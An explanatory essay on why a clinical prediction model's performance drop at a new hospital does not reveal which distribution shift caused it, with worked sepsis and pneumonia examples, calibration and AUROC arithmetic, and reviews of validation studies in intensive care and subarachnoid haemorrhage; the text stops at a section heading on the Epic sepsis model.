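# Why a Clinical Model's Performance Drop at a New Hospital Does Not Show Which Change Caused It

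## What external validation tests, and how hospitals and years differ

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates a patient's risk from several facts, such as age, symptoms and blood results. The risk may be of having a disease now (a diagnostic model) or of a later event (a prognostic model). Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19, and note that very few clinical prediction models reach routine use.

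Suppose hospital A builds a score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The score uses each adult ward patient's age, temperature, heart rate, white-cell count and lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) to estimate the probability that the patient will develop sepsis within 24 hours. Hospital A is the source, the setting whose data trained the model. Hospital B, which wants to use the score, is the target.

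### Internal, external and temporal validation

The easiest test is to run the finished score on the same patients whose records were used to build it. This is also the least informative test, because a model fitted to a limited number of records picks up chance patterns in those records along with real ones, a problem called overfitting. Internal validation corrects for overfitting by estimating how well the score would do on new patients from the same population. In ten-fold cross-validation, for instance, A's analysts divide the records into ten groups, build the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on each group once.

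External validation means testing a finished model on data from a setting that played no part in building it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the model is not refitted at this stage. B's analysts apply the score as A specified it, compute a risk for each of B's patients, and compare those risks with what happened. The test mostly checks whether the original result reproduces if B closely resembles A, but it checks whether the model transports if B treats a different sort of patient.

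Temporal validation tests a model on data from later years. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* treats a change of place as the harder test, since staff in different places are likely to measure and interpret the same variables differently. It also describes domain validation, which tests the model on a different kind of patient, such as children instead of adults.

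The size of a performance drop depends on the baseline score. Comparing B's result with A's result on the training data wrongly counts overfitting as an effect of the new hospital. A's internally validated result is the fairer baseline.

### The scores a test returns

Suppose the sepsis score gives five patients risks of 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%, and the third and fifth later develop sepsis.

A loss is a penalty for a single prediction. It is larger when the predicted risk is further from what happened, so lower values are better. Log loss, a common choice, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. The fifth patient has a log loss of −ln(0.8) = 0.22, the third has −ln(0.3) = 1.20, and the average over all five is 0.53. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting sepsis as 1 and no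 sepsis as 0. For these five patients, it is (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.7² + 0.6² + 0.2²)/5 = 0.19.

The Brier score also depends on how common the outcome is. A model that gives every patient the average risk scores 0.25 where half the patients have the outcome and 0.09 where a tenth do. Brier scores from two hospitals with different sepsis rates are therefore not directly comparable.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also called the c-statistic. If every patient who developed sepsis is paired with every patient who did not, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient with sepsis had the higher predicted risk. The five patients make six pairs, and the model ranks only one of them wrongly (the third patient against the fourth), so the AUROC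 is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

The AUROC depends only on how the predicted risks are ranked. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this limit by shrinking every risk by the same factor. Dividing the five risks above by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83, but a patient on the verge of sepsis now gets a risk of 8%, and the Brier score nearly doubles, to 0.36.

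What has gone wrong in that case is calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. Analysts usually summarise it by fitting a second, very small model to the target's data:

logit P(y = 1) = α + β · logit(p̂)

Here p̂ is the predicted risk, y is 1 if the patient develops sepsis, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The calibration intercept is the estimate of α with β held at 1, and it should be 0. The calibration slope is the estimate of β when β is free to vary, and it should be 1. If the score gives everyone in a group a risk of 20% and only 10% develop sepsis, the intercept is ln(1/9) − ln(1/4) = −0.81. A negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high on average.

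The slope measures whether the predicted risks are spread too widely or too narrowly. Suppose two equal groups have predicted risks of 10% and 90%, but sepsis develops in 20% and 80% of them. The average prediction is right, but the predictions are too extreme at both ends, and the slope is 0.63. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that overfitting alone can produce a slope below 1 on new data. A low slope at B therefore need not reflect anything particular to B.

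### Two ways to split a hospital's data

Write x for everything the score reads about a patient and y for the outcome. A hospital's data then follow a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome. It factorises in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

In the left-hand split, p(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability of the outcome given those inputs. In the right-hand split, p(y) is how common the outcome is, and p(x|y) is how the inputs are distributed among patients with the outcome and among patients without it.

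To compare the two, suppose x records only whether lactate is raised. Of 1,000 patients at A, 100 develop sepsis, and 80 of those 100 have raised lactate. So do 90 of the other 900. Raised lactate therefore occurs in 17% of patients, and 47% of those patients develop sepsis, so the proportion with both is 0.17 × 0.47 = 0.08, or 80 patients. The same 80 patients can be counted by starting with sepsis. 10% of patients develop it, and 80% of those have raised lactate, which gives 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08.

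Distribution shift is any difference in p(x, y) between source and target. Its main kinds are named for the factor of p(x, y) that changes while the other stays the same.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, the share of patients with raised lactate might be twice as high at B as at A, at 34%, while a given lactate result carries the same risk of sepsis at both hospitals. Sepsis would then be more common at B, at about 18%, only because more patients are in the high-risk group.

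In outcome shift, which many papers call concept shift, p(y|x) changes. For example, only 30% of B's patients with raised lactate might develop sepsis, because B gives antibiotics sooner.

In prevalence shift, or label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. Suppose 20% of B's patients develop sepsis, and lactate is still raised in 80% of them and in 10% of everyone else. The risk for a patient with raised lactate then increases from 47% to 67%. A pure prevalence shift therefore changes both p(x) and p(y|x), the two terms of the left-hand factorisation. The names of the shifts overlap because they refer to different factorisations of the same joint distribution.

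Acquisition shift is a change in the equipment or procedure used to record a patient's data. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) write z for the patient's true, unobserved physical state and treat x as an imperfect measurement of it, so acquisition shift is a change in p(x|z). Suppose B's analyser reads lactate 0.5 units higher than A's. A patient recorded at 2.5 at B would be recorded at 2.0 at A, so with the other inputs equal, p(y|x = 2.5) at B equals p(y|x = 2.0) at A. Both p(x) and p(y|x) therefore differ between the hospitals, even though the patients' health is the same.

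Usage varies. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) both classify differences between scanners as covariate shift. That works if patients with the same recorded image have the same risk whichever scanner produced it. This may be roughly true for a fracture that is clearly visible on any scanner, but it is false for the lactate reading.

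### What differs between two hospitals, or two periods

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) sorts the real differences into changes in technology, population and setting, and behaviour. A finer list is more useful for matching each difference to the distribution. It applies to differences between hospitals A and B, and almost as well to differences between A today and A six years ago.

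| What differs | Example for the sepsis score | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | B treats more people over 80 and more people on chemotherapy | p(x) and p(y); also p(y\|x) if the score has no input for the difference |
| Referral and admission | Smaller hospitals send B their sickest patients | p(x) and p(y); also p(y\|x) if doctors select on signs the score does not read |
| Test ordering | B's doctors order lactate only when they are worried | p(x) and p(y\|x) |
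| Devices | B's analyser reads higher | p(x\|z), and through it p(x) and p(y\|x) |
| Coding and software | A new record system stores temperature differently | p(x\|z), and through it p(x) and p(y\|x) |
| Treatment | B gives antibiotics earlier | p(y\|x) and p(y); p(x) as well if treatment alters later readings |
| Outcome definition | A reviews charts to decide who had sepsis, B counts billing codes | p(y\|x) and p(y), often p(x\|y) |
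| Missing data | B's night staff skip some measurements | p(x); also p(y\|x) if the gaps depend on how ill the patient is |

These differences can be large even among hospitals that follow one protocol. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours that recruited patients at 17 centres in seven countries. Mean age ranged from 43 to 56 years across the nine largest centres. The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres and in 10% elsewhere. Researchers also record outcomes differently. Across 27 studies of models for delirium, they used many different assessment methods, and some checked patients once while others checked more than once a day.

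Changes over time can be abrupt. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, cites insurance claims from more than 18 million American adults around the switch from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases. One in six diagnostic categories immediately changed in frequency by more than 20%, even though the patients and their illnesses were the same.

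### One difference, several shifts

A single difference between hospitals usually produces more than one of the changes in the table's right-hand column. Suppose hospitals A and B have identical patients, 1,000 each, of whom 100 develop sepsis. A measures lactate in everyone. B measures it only in the 200 who look ill, and 80 of those develop sepsis. The share of patients with a lactate result falls from 100% at A to 20% at B, which is a change in p(x). Among patients who have a result, the risk of sepsis rises from 10% to 40%, a change in p(y|x). Among patients with sepsis, the share with a result falls from 100% to 80%, a change in p(x|y). All three changes occur because B's doctors order the test more selectively, and only the prevalence of sepsis stays the same. The example is realistic, since for many laboratory tests, according to Finlayson and colleagues, the time of the order matters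 more to a predictive model than the result does.

A difference in patients can also change p(y|x) if the score leaves out a variable that affects risk. Suppose that among people with one particular set of readings, those with weakened immune systems have a 30% risk of sepsis and the rest have a 10% risk, and that the score has no input for immune status. If 20% of these people at A have weakened immune systems, the risk for those readings is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%. At B, where half do, it is 20%. The biology is the same at both hospitals, but p(y|x) differs because x does not include immune status.

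The data also mix the effects of admission and treatment. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of a model that learned from admitted patients that asthma goes with a lower risk of death. Where doctors do not admit asthmatic patients, the same prediction is dangerously wrong. A successful score can also make its own predictions inaccurate. If its alerts lead doctors to prevent some cases of sepsis, the risk for a given set of inputs is no longer what it was when hospital A collected the training data.

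Changes in payment rules can affect which patients receive the outcome label. After the United States government introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and reported mortality among patients with a sepsis diagnosis fell. The most likely explanation is that hospitals had begun to give the label to milder cases. That would raise p(y), raise p(y|x) for moderately ill patients, and change p(x|y), because the typical patient with the label would be less sick.

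The pandemic caused several of these changes at once. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis alert because it was giving false alarms. The mix of patients had changed, and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed too, because a virus was now causing much of the fever. New diagnosis codes were introduced during the same period, and *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* notes that both the frequency of codes and the relationships between them changed. Khattak, Subasri and colleagues (2023) write in *MLHOps* that the kinds of shift can occur together or lead to one another.

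When B's analysts test A's score, then, they change the patients, the referrals, the ordering habits, the machines, the codes, the treatments, the definition of sepsis and the pattern of gaps, all in one step. The score itself, f, stays fixed. What comes back, for whichever loss ℓ they have chosen, is

Δ = E_B[ℓ(f(x), y)] − E_A[ℓ(f(x), y)]

which is the average loss at B minus the average loss at A, perhaps with a change in AUROC and two calibration figures beside it. Many different mixtures of shifts could produce the same Δ. The question is what else anyone would need to know before naming the difference that caused it, or the differences that the score can withstand.

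## Theory: why one performance drop fits many causes

Very different changes at a hospital can produce the same Δ. In an invented example, a model uses patients' records to classify them as having pneumonia or not. At hospital A, the source, 80% of patients are simple cases, and the model gets 10% of them wrong. The other 20% are complex cases, meaning patients with several illnesses, and it gets 30% of them wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.

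Hospitals C, D and E then test the model on their own patients.

| Hospital | Share of simple cases | Error on simple cases | Share of complex cases | Error on complex cases | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (source) | 80% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 14% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 80% | 17.5% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| E | 50% | 5% | 50% | 23% | 14% |

C has a higher proportion of complex patients than A, but the model does as well on each kind of patient as it did at A. D has the same mix of patients as A but uses a new coding system, which garbles a field the model relies on in simple cases. Both hospitals report an error of 20%.

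E has the same mix of patients as C, but its records are more complete than A's, so the model makes fewer mistakes on both kinds of patient. The effects of the two shifts cancel, so E reports no drop even though its patients and records both differ from A's.

Write q for the share of simple cases, and e₁ and e₂ for the error rates on simple and complex cases. The overall error is then

E = q·e₁ + (1 − q)·e₂

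A test that returns only E gives one equation with three unknowns, and infinitely many combinations of values satisfy it. Knowing A's values does not show which combination holds at the new hospital, because any of the three could have changed.

The cause matters to anyone who wants to use the result elsewhere. Suppose hospital F has A's mix of patients and has just adopted D's new codes. Its analysts hear only that the model's error rose to 20% at another hospital. They will expect an error of 14% at F if they attribute the rise to that hospital's patients, but 20% if they attribute it to the codes.

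The two hospitals also need different repairs. At D, a table that translates the new codes back into the old ones would return the error to 14%. The same table would not help at C, which never changed its codes. Doctors at C could check the model's output on complex cases, or the developers could retrain the model on more such cases. Neither step would fix the errors on simple cases at D.

Reporting the error separately for simple and complex cases distinguishes C from D, but the same problem can recur within the simple cases. Suppose some of these patients arrive within a day of falling ill, when pneumonia is harder to recognise, and the records don't include the time of onset. The model gets 25% of these early arrivals wrong and 5% of the other simple cases. If a quarter of A's simple cases arrive early, the error on simple cases is 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%. If 62.5% of D's simple cases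 arrive early, the error is 17.5%. The rise that looked like a coding fault could therefore come from patients seeking help sooner.

### The same change in loss from opposite causes

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general example, in which cause and effect can swap places. A model predicts a quantity y from a single input x with the formula f(x) = φx, where φ is a fixed number. The loss is the squared error, (y − φx)².

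In the first scenario y causes x, as when the severity of an infection raises the level of a marker in the blood. At the source, y follows a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and variance 1, and x = y + ε, where ε is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The prediction misses by

y − φx = (1 − φ)y − φε

The average of y² is μ₁² + 1, and the cross term averages to zero because ε is independent of y. The average loss is therefore (1 − φ)²(μ₁² + 1) + φ². If the target's patients have more severe infections, so that the mean of y moves to μ₂ and nothing else changes, the loss changes by

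(1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²)

In the second scenario, x causes y, as when the dose of a drug determines how far blood pressure falls. Here x has mean μ₁ and variance 1, and y = x + ε. The prediction error is (1 − φ)x + ε, so the average loss is (1 − φ)²(μ₁² + 1) + 1. If the target hospital gives larger doses and the mean of x moves to μ₂, the average loss again changes by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²).

With φ = 0.5 and a mean that moves from 0 to 2, the loss rises from 0.5 to 1.5 in the first scenario and from 1.25 to 2.25 in the second, an increase of 1 both times. A correct attribution would assign all of the increase to the mechanism that generates y in the first scenario and to the mechanism that generates x in the second. No procedure can produce both answers from the increase alone. This is why Zhang and colleagues call the attribution problem "ill-specified" unless the analyst knows how the mechanisms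 can change. The analyst also cannot always work out first which variable causes which, because observational data alone do not generally reveal the direction of causation.

An analyst with full records from both sites, rather than just the size of the performance drop, could tell these two scenarios apart, because p(y|x) changes in the first and stays the same in the second. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that some methods divide a performance change between changes in the inputs and changes in the input–outcome relationship without causal assumptions.

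Such a division is arithmetically correct but may not identify the cause. In the first scenario with φ = 0.5, the average loss at any given x is μ²/4 + 1/2, where μ is the mean of y, so it does not depend on x. An analyst who splits the joint distribution into p(x) and p(y|x) will therefore attribute the whole increase to p(y|x) and report an outcome shift. A colleague who splits the same data into p(y) and p(x|y) will attribute the whole increase to p(y), the equivalent of a prevalence shift. Both calculations are correct, but the analysts must also know that severity drives the marker to conclude that the second description matches what happened.

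Choosing the split with only one changed factor would give the right answer here. I would be wary of doing so routinely in hospitals, though, where patients, codes and treatments tend to change together.

When two shifts occur together, their combined effect need not equal the sum of their separate effects. A hospital with C's patients and D's codes would have an error of 0.5 × 17.5% + 0.5 × 30% = 23.75%. Each shift alone adds 6 percentage points, but together they add 9.75 rather than 12, because the new codes affect only simple cases and this hospital has fewer of them.

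Two shifts can also increase the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and colleagues analyse a case where y = θx plus noise, and both θ and the mean of x change. Suppose that at the source θ is 1 and x has mean 0 and variance 1, and that the model has learned the relationship exactly, so φ = 1. Moving only the mean of x to 2 adds nothing to the loss. Lowering only θ to 0.5 adds 0.25. Doing both adds 1.25, because the model's wrong slope produces larger errors at larger values of x. The extra 1.0 comes from the two shifts together, so any division of the total between them needs a rule for sharing it. Zhang and colleagues use Shapley values, a rule from game theory.

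### What a passed test shows

If only the mean of x had shifted in that last case, performance would not have dropped, and the model might have seemed robust. But the same shift harms performance once θ changes as well. A good result at a new hospital is therefore evidence about the particular combination of shifts that occurred there.

The shifts also have to be large enough to detect. If the share of complex cases rises from 20% to 25%, the pneumonia model's error rises from 14% to 15%. With 500 test patients, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the test could not reliably detect that change. The shifts must also affect the particular model being tested. D's new codes would be harmless to a model that doesn't use the garbled field, and that model's success at D would be little evidence of how well it handles bad data in the fields it does use.

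*All models are local* (2023) concludes that an external validation supports claims only about the population, facility and period it covered. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of how stable results can be, but still recommends checking them in several diverse patient groups, because one external dataset may not represent the variety outside the source. The diversity of the groups matters more than their number, because ten hospitals that all share A's coding system cannot show how new codes would affect the model's performance.

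Researchers who study domain generalisation, or how models perform on data from settings they were not trained on, have run into this problem on a large scale. They compare models on benchmarks, which are shared collections of source and target data. On many benchmarks, the models that are most accurate at the source are also the most accurate at the target, a pattern called accuracy on the line. This suggests that developers need only improve accuracy at the source to improve it at the target. It also seems to suggest that models rarely suffer from spurious correlations, which are patterns that help at the source but do not hold everywhere.

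Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the pattern comes from the choice of test data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the argument with a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis to treat the condition. A model can score well on these images by detecting the tube.

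A hypothetical example shows why an external test may miss this. Suppose 100 of 200 X-rays show a collapsed lung, 80 of those 100 patients have a tube, and no other patient does. A model that detects only the tube is right on 180 images, or 90%, while a model that uses the lung itself is right on, say, 85%. At a second hospital with the same treatment habits, the two models again score 90% and 85%, so switching from the lung model to the tube model raises accuracy at both hospitals. But in a group of untreated patients, half of whom have a collapsed lung, the tube model misses every collapsed lung and scores 50%, while the lung model still scores 85%.

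Salaudeen and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on a spurious correlation, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmark datasets they audited still display accuracy on the line, so they called these datasets misspecified, meaning unsuited to testing whether models rely on spurious correlations.

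A misspecified benchmark still measures how well a model performs on the benchmark's target data. It may even reflect performance in ordinary use fairly well if hospitals seldom differ in ways that hurt models that rely on shortcuts. How often hospitals differ in those ways is an empirical question, and we cannot settle it with benchmarks that lack such differences.

A model may also fail on part of a target dataset even when its average performance looks fine. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for subsets of target examples on which models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the target data. Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that chest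 X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disorders of the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity. A search designed to find bad subsets will tend to find some, so their existence alone is weak evidence, but they are harder to dismiss when they are large or match recognisable medical conditions. As at hospital E, gains in some patients can mask losses in others.

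### Models that tie on one test and part on another

Older work varied the model instead of the hospital, keeping the data fixed. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out source data. Those models may have learned different things, and testing them on that data does not distinguish them.

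In one example, researchers trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury, using the records of 703,782 patients. On the ordinary test, the models' normalised area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more true cases with fewer false alarms, ranged from 34.59 to 36.61. When the researchers altered the timing of tests and the pattern of laboratory orders in the data, the models' scores fell and spread further apart. In another example, ten models for reading photographs of the retina differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. Their results diverged on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

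The retinal result suggests that the effect of a shift also depends on the model. All ten models were tested on images from the same new camera, but the size of the drop depended on which model the developers happened to have kept. A hospital that blames the camera is right in one sense, since performance would not have fallen without it. It would also be right to blame the training procedure, which left the model's behaviour on such images to chance. D'Amour and colleagues also found that results on different stress tests were only weakly correlated, so a model that performs well under one change may not do so under another. They recommend choosing stress tests that match the intended application.

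Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) state in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that external validation supports "only limited conclusions" about a model's performance in the place where it will be used if the evaluators cannot fully describe how their datasets differ, or if the datasets are too similar.

### What would break the tie

More measurements settle some cases. Separate error rates for simple and complex patients distinguish C from D, and a record of when symptoms began would show whether D's patients arrive earlier. Another hospital with the right combination of features can also help, such as F, which has the old mix and the new codes.

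Outcome labels, which record which patients turned out to have the condition, are especially valuable. In the sepsis example, 17% of hospital A's patients have raised lactate and 10% develop sepsis. Hospital B at first knows only that 24% of its patients have raised lactate. A simple rule that predicts sepsis whenever lactate is raised is wrong for 11% of A's patients. Under a pure covariate shift, each lactate result carries the same risk as at A, so about 13% of B's patients develop sepsis, and the rule is wrong for 14.5% of all B's patients. Under a pure prevalence shift, 20% develop sepsis and the rule is wrong for 12%. B's lactate results fit both explanations equally well, but B can tell them apart once it counts its sepsis cases.

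Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an analyst with complete knowledge of the source and of the target's inputs, but no target labels, can determine an arbitrary model's accuracy at the target only if some further assumption fixes p(y|x) there. No single method of estimating accuracy without target labels can therefore work for every kind of shift. An external validation has labels and can measure the drop directly, but the labels do not show why p(x, y) changed.

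Assumptions can help separate the causes of a performance drop when the data alone cannot. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) assumes that the outcome and only a few inputs have shifted, while the distribution of the remaining inputs, given those, is unchanged. If the remaining inputs are informative enough, the target hospital's unlabelled data then determine the whole joint distribution of inputs and outcome. The method fails when too many inputs may have shifted, because too little stays fixed to determine the estimate. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead assumes that the causal structure is the same at every hospital, which allows it to separate the effect of how experts annotate scans from the effect of how scanners produce them. Both results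 depend on their assumptions, which have to be justified with knowledge of the hospitals.

Intervention relies less on such knowledge. To test the coding explanation at D, analysts could take A's simple cases, rewrite their records in D's codes, and run the model again. The patients are the same in both runs, so a change in the patient mix cannot explain a difference. If the error rises from 10% to 17.5%, the new codes are enough to produce the whole drop. If it stays at 10%, the analysts should look for another cause, perhaps when patients arrive.

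Many differences between hospitals cannot be varied experimentally. Nobody can change a patient's age or immune status, and withholding antibiotics to test a sepsis score would be unethical. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that collecting new datasets with planned differences can be too expensive or impossible. Their method searches existing data for the patients on whom a chosen kind of shift would most reduce the model's performance, but it cannot cover events that never occur in those data. For example, records from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model would perform in intensive care.

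Salaudeen and colleagues suggest building benchmarks around natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can break correlations that would otherwise hold everywhere. A pandemic is therefore a good test of whether a model relies on those correlations, but it is a poor way to isolate a single cause. For the sepsis alert at the University of Michigan Hospital in 2020, the patients and the meaning of a fever changed at the same time.

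## Observation: what tests at new hospitals have found

Clinical models usually lose some performance at a new hospital, but the loss varies widely, and some models do better there than at the source hospital. Researchers have often measured this in intensive care, where hospitals record a lot of data about each patient and two large American datasets are open to outside researchers.

### Intensive-care models

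*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive-care patients. Only 84 of the models were tested at a different hospital. Among the 82 with a reported AUROC, the AUROC fell by 0.037 on average. About half of the models lost more than 0.05, and 5.5% gained more than 0.05. The largest loss was 0.391 and the largest gain was 0.140.

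The average AUROC loss of 0.037 is small, but the AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Rockenschaub and colleagues point to a 2019 public contest in predicting sepsis, where the AUROC also fell only mildly at a new hospital. The contest also used a utility score that rewarded warnings given between 12 hours before the onset of sepsis and 3 hours after it. By that score, the predictions at the new hospital were worse than making no predictions. This can happen when a model's risk estimates are all too high at the new hospital but the ranking of patients stays the same. The AUROC is then unchanged, but many more patients cross the threshold for an alarm.

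The 84 tests leave open several explanations for a drop in performance. Patients at the new hospital may have been harder to rank, or its staff may have measured and coded things differently. Missing data may also have contributed, and 22 of the studies did not specify how they handled it. Many of the tests also moved models between the same few places. Seventy of the 84 studies used one or both of the open American datasets, MIMIC (a single Boston hospital) and eICU (a large group of hospitals), and 36 used no other data.

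Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend also training a fresh model on the new hospital's data when the two groups of patients may not be comparable. Suppose the original model's AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.78 at the new hospital. If the fresh model also reaches only 0.78, the new hospital's patients are probably just harder to rank from these inputs. If it reaches 0.85, the original model is missing something about the new hospital, though the comparison doesn't show whether that is a difference in treatment, devices or coding.

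Part of the spread in the review comes from comparing different algorithms, outcomes and sample sizes. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, held those constant. For each of the ten largest hospitals in eICU, they trained a logistic regression to predict death in hospital. Each model used the same 14 variables from the patient's first 24 hours in intensive care, and the data included 1,631 patients from each hospital. They then tested each model at the other nine hospitals and repeated the process on 100 random subsamples.

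The median AUROC at the target was 0.80, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.78 and 0.83. Calibration was less stable. The median slope was 0.85, with the middle half between 0.73 and 0.98, so most models predicted risks that were too extreme. The median change in AUROC from source to target was −0.018, and the middle half of the changes ran from −0.065 to +0.032, so more than a quarter of the transfers raised the AUROC. The AUROC fell much more for models from the largest hospital, where unusually few patients died, with a median change of −0.087.

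Singh and colleagues also compared false-negative rates, the share of deaths for which the predicted risk was below the cut-off. They put African American, Hispanic and Asian patients in one group and everyone else in another. The two groups' rates differed by a median of 9 percentage points, with the middle half of the differences between 5 and 17 points. Which group fared worse depended on the pair of hospitals, and the pattern was not visible in either the AUROC or the calibration slope. Some of it must be due to chance, because one hospital had only 74 patients in the minority group. At typical death rates of 4% to 9%, three to seven of them would die, so missing one more death would raise the false-negative rate by 14 points or more.

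Overfitting is another possible cause, since it can push the slope below 1 on its own. At those death rates, 1,631 patients include roughly 60 to 150 deaths, which is few for a model with 14 inputs. When Singh and colleagues pooled the hospitals into four regions and used 5,000 patients from each, the median slope rose to 0.97 and the median change in AUROC shrank to −0.001. The models may have learned more general patterns from the mixture of hospitals, but the training sets were also three times as large, and pooled regions probably resemble one another more than single hospitals do.

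Singh and colleagues looked for causes using Fast Causal Inference, an algorithm that tests which variables remain associated when others are held fixed, then draws the causal links that could produce those associations. They included the hospital as a variable, so an arrow from the hospital to temperature, for example, means that temperatures differ between hospitals in a way that the other recorded variables do not account for. The algorithm drew arrows from the hospital to age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory tests. The remaining vital signs and tests differed between hospitals only through their links with other variables.

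This narrows down which variables might explain the drop, but a difference in any one of them still has several possible explanations. An arrow to temperature could mean that one hospital has more feverish patients, uses different thermometers, or takes temperatures more often. Frequency matters because the model uses the worst reading of the first day, which tends to be more extreme when there are more readings. The graph also does not measure how much of the lost AUROC each variable accounts for. All pairs of hospitals differed significantly in their data, yet the size of the difference correlated only weakly with the loss of performance. The database has no record of patient load or budgets, which may affect both care and outcomes.

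### A haemorrhage model in 14 cohorts

Results can vary even more when the datasets come from separate research projects. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* (De Winkel, Maas and colleagues, 2024) examines a model for patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) from a burst aneurysm. The model predicts whether the patient will have a poor outcome, such as severe disability or death, at least three months later. Its six inputs are age, previous high blood pressure, neurological condition on admission, the amount of blood on the brain scan, and the size and location of the aneurysm.

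De Winkel and colleagues had data on 11,931 patients from 14 trials and hospital registries. They fitted the model on 13 of these cohorts, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until they had tested on every cohort. Strictly speaking, this tests the method of building the model rather than one fixed model, because the coefficients change slightly each time.

The c-statistic was 0.77 in internal validation and averaged 0.74 across the 14 tests. It ranged from 0.52 in a trial called IMASH, barely better than random guessing, to 0.84 in a registry at Columbia University. A team with only one of these two datasets would have reported the model as useless or excellent depending on which one it had. The calibration intercept ranged from −1.40 to 0.75 and the slope from 0.10 to 1.31. The researchers estimated that chance accounted for a tenth or less of the variation in each of these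 measures.

The cohorts differed in many ways that could affect a model's performance. Enrolment spanned 30 years and four continents. The share of patients who arrived in poor neurological condition ranged from 0% to 78%. One trial had excluded about 90% of the patients it screened, which left a uniform group that would be hard to rank with any model. The projects also assessed outcomes on different scales and at different times, from three months to a year after the haemorrhage.

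De Winkel and colleagues estimated that a model with correct risks would reach a c-statistic of 0.78 among IMASH's patients. These patients were therefore not unusually hard to rank, which counts against the researchers' view that case mix explains the model's low c-statistic there. Either the relationship between the inputs and the outcome or the way the trial recorded them must have differed. IMASH had no data on the size or location of the aneurysm, so the researchers filled in both by statistical imputation. The Leeds cohort, which had the second-lowest c-statistic (0.66), also lacked both, but so did the Chicago cohort, where the model reached 0.73. Missing inputs may have contributed, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

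Here too, the overall difference between datasets did not predict performance well. De Winkel and colleagues trained a second model to distinguish each test cohort's patients from the rest. It distinguished the patients of one small German trial very well, with a c-statistic of 0.93, yet the haemorrhage model still reached 0.75 on them. It distinguished the Leeds patients much less well (0.69), but the haemorrhage model performed badly on them. A large shift in features that a model handles well can reduce its performance less than a small shift in a feature that it handles poorly.

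### The Epic sepsis model

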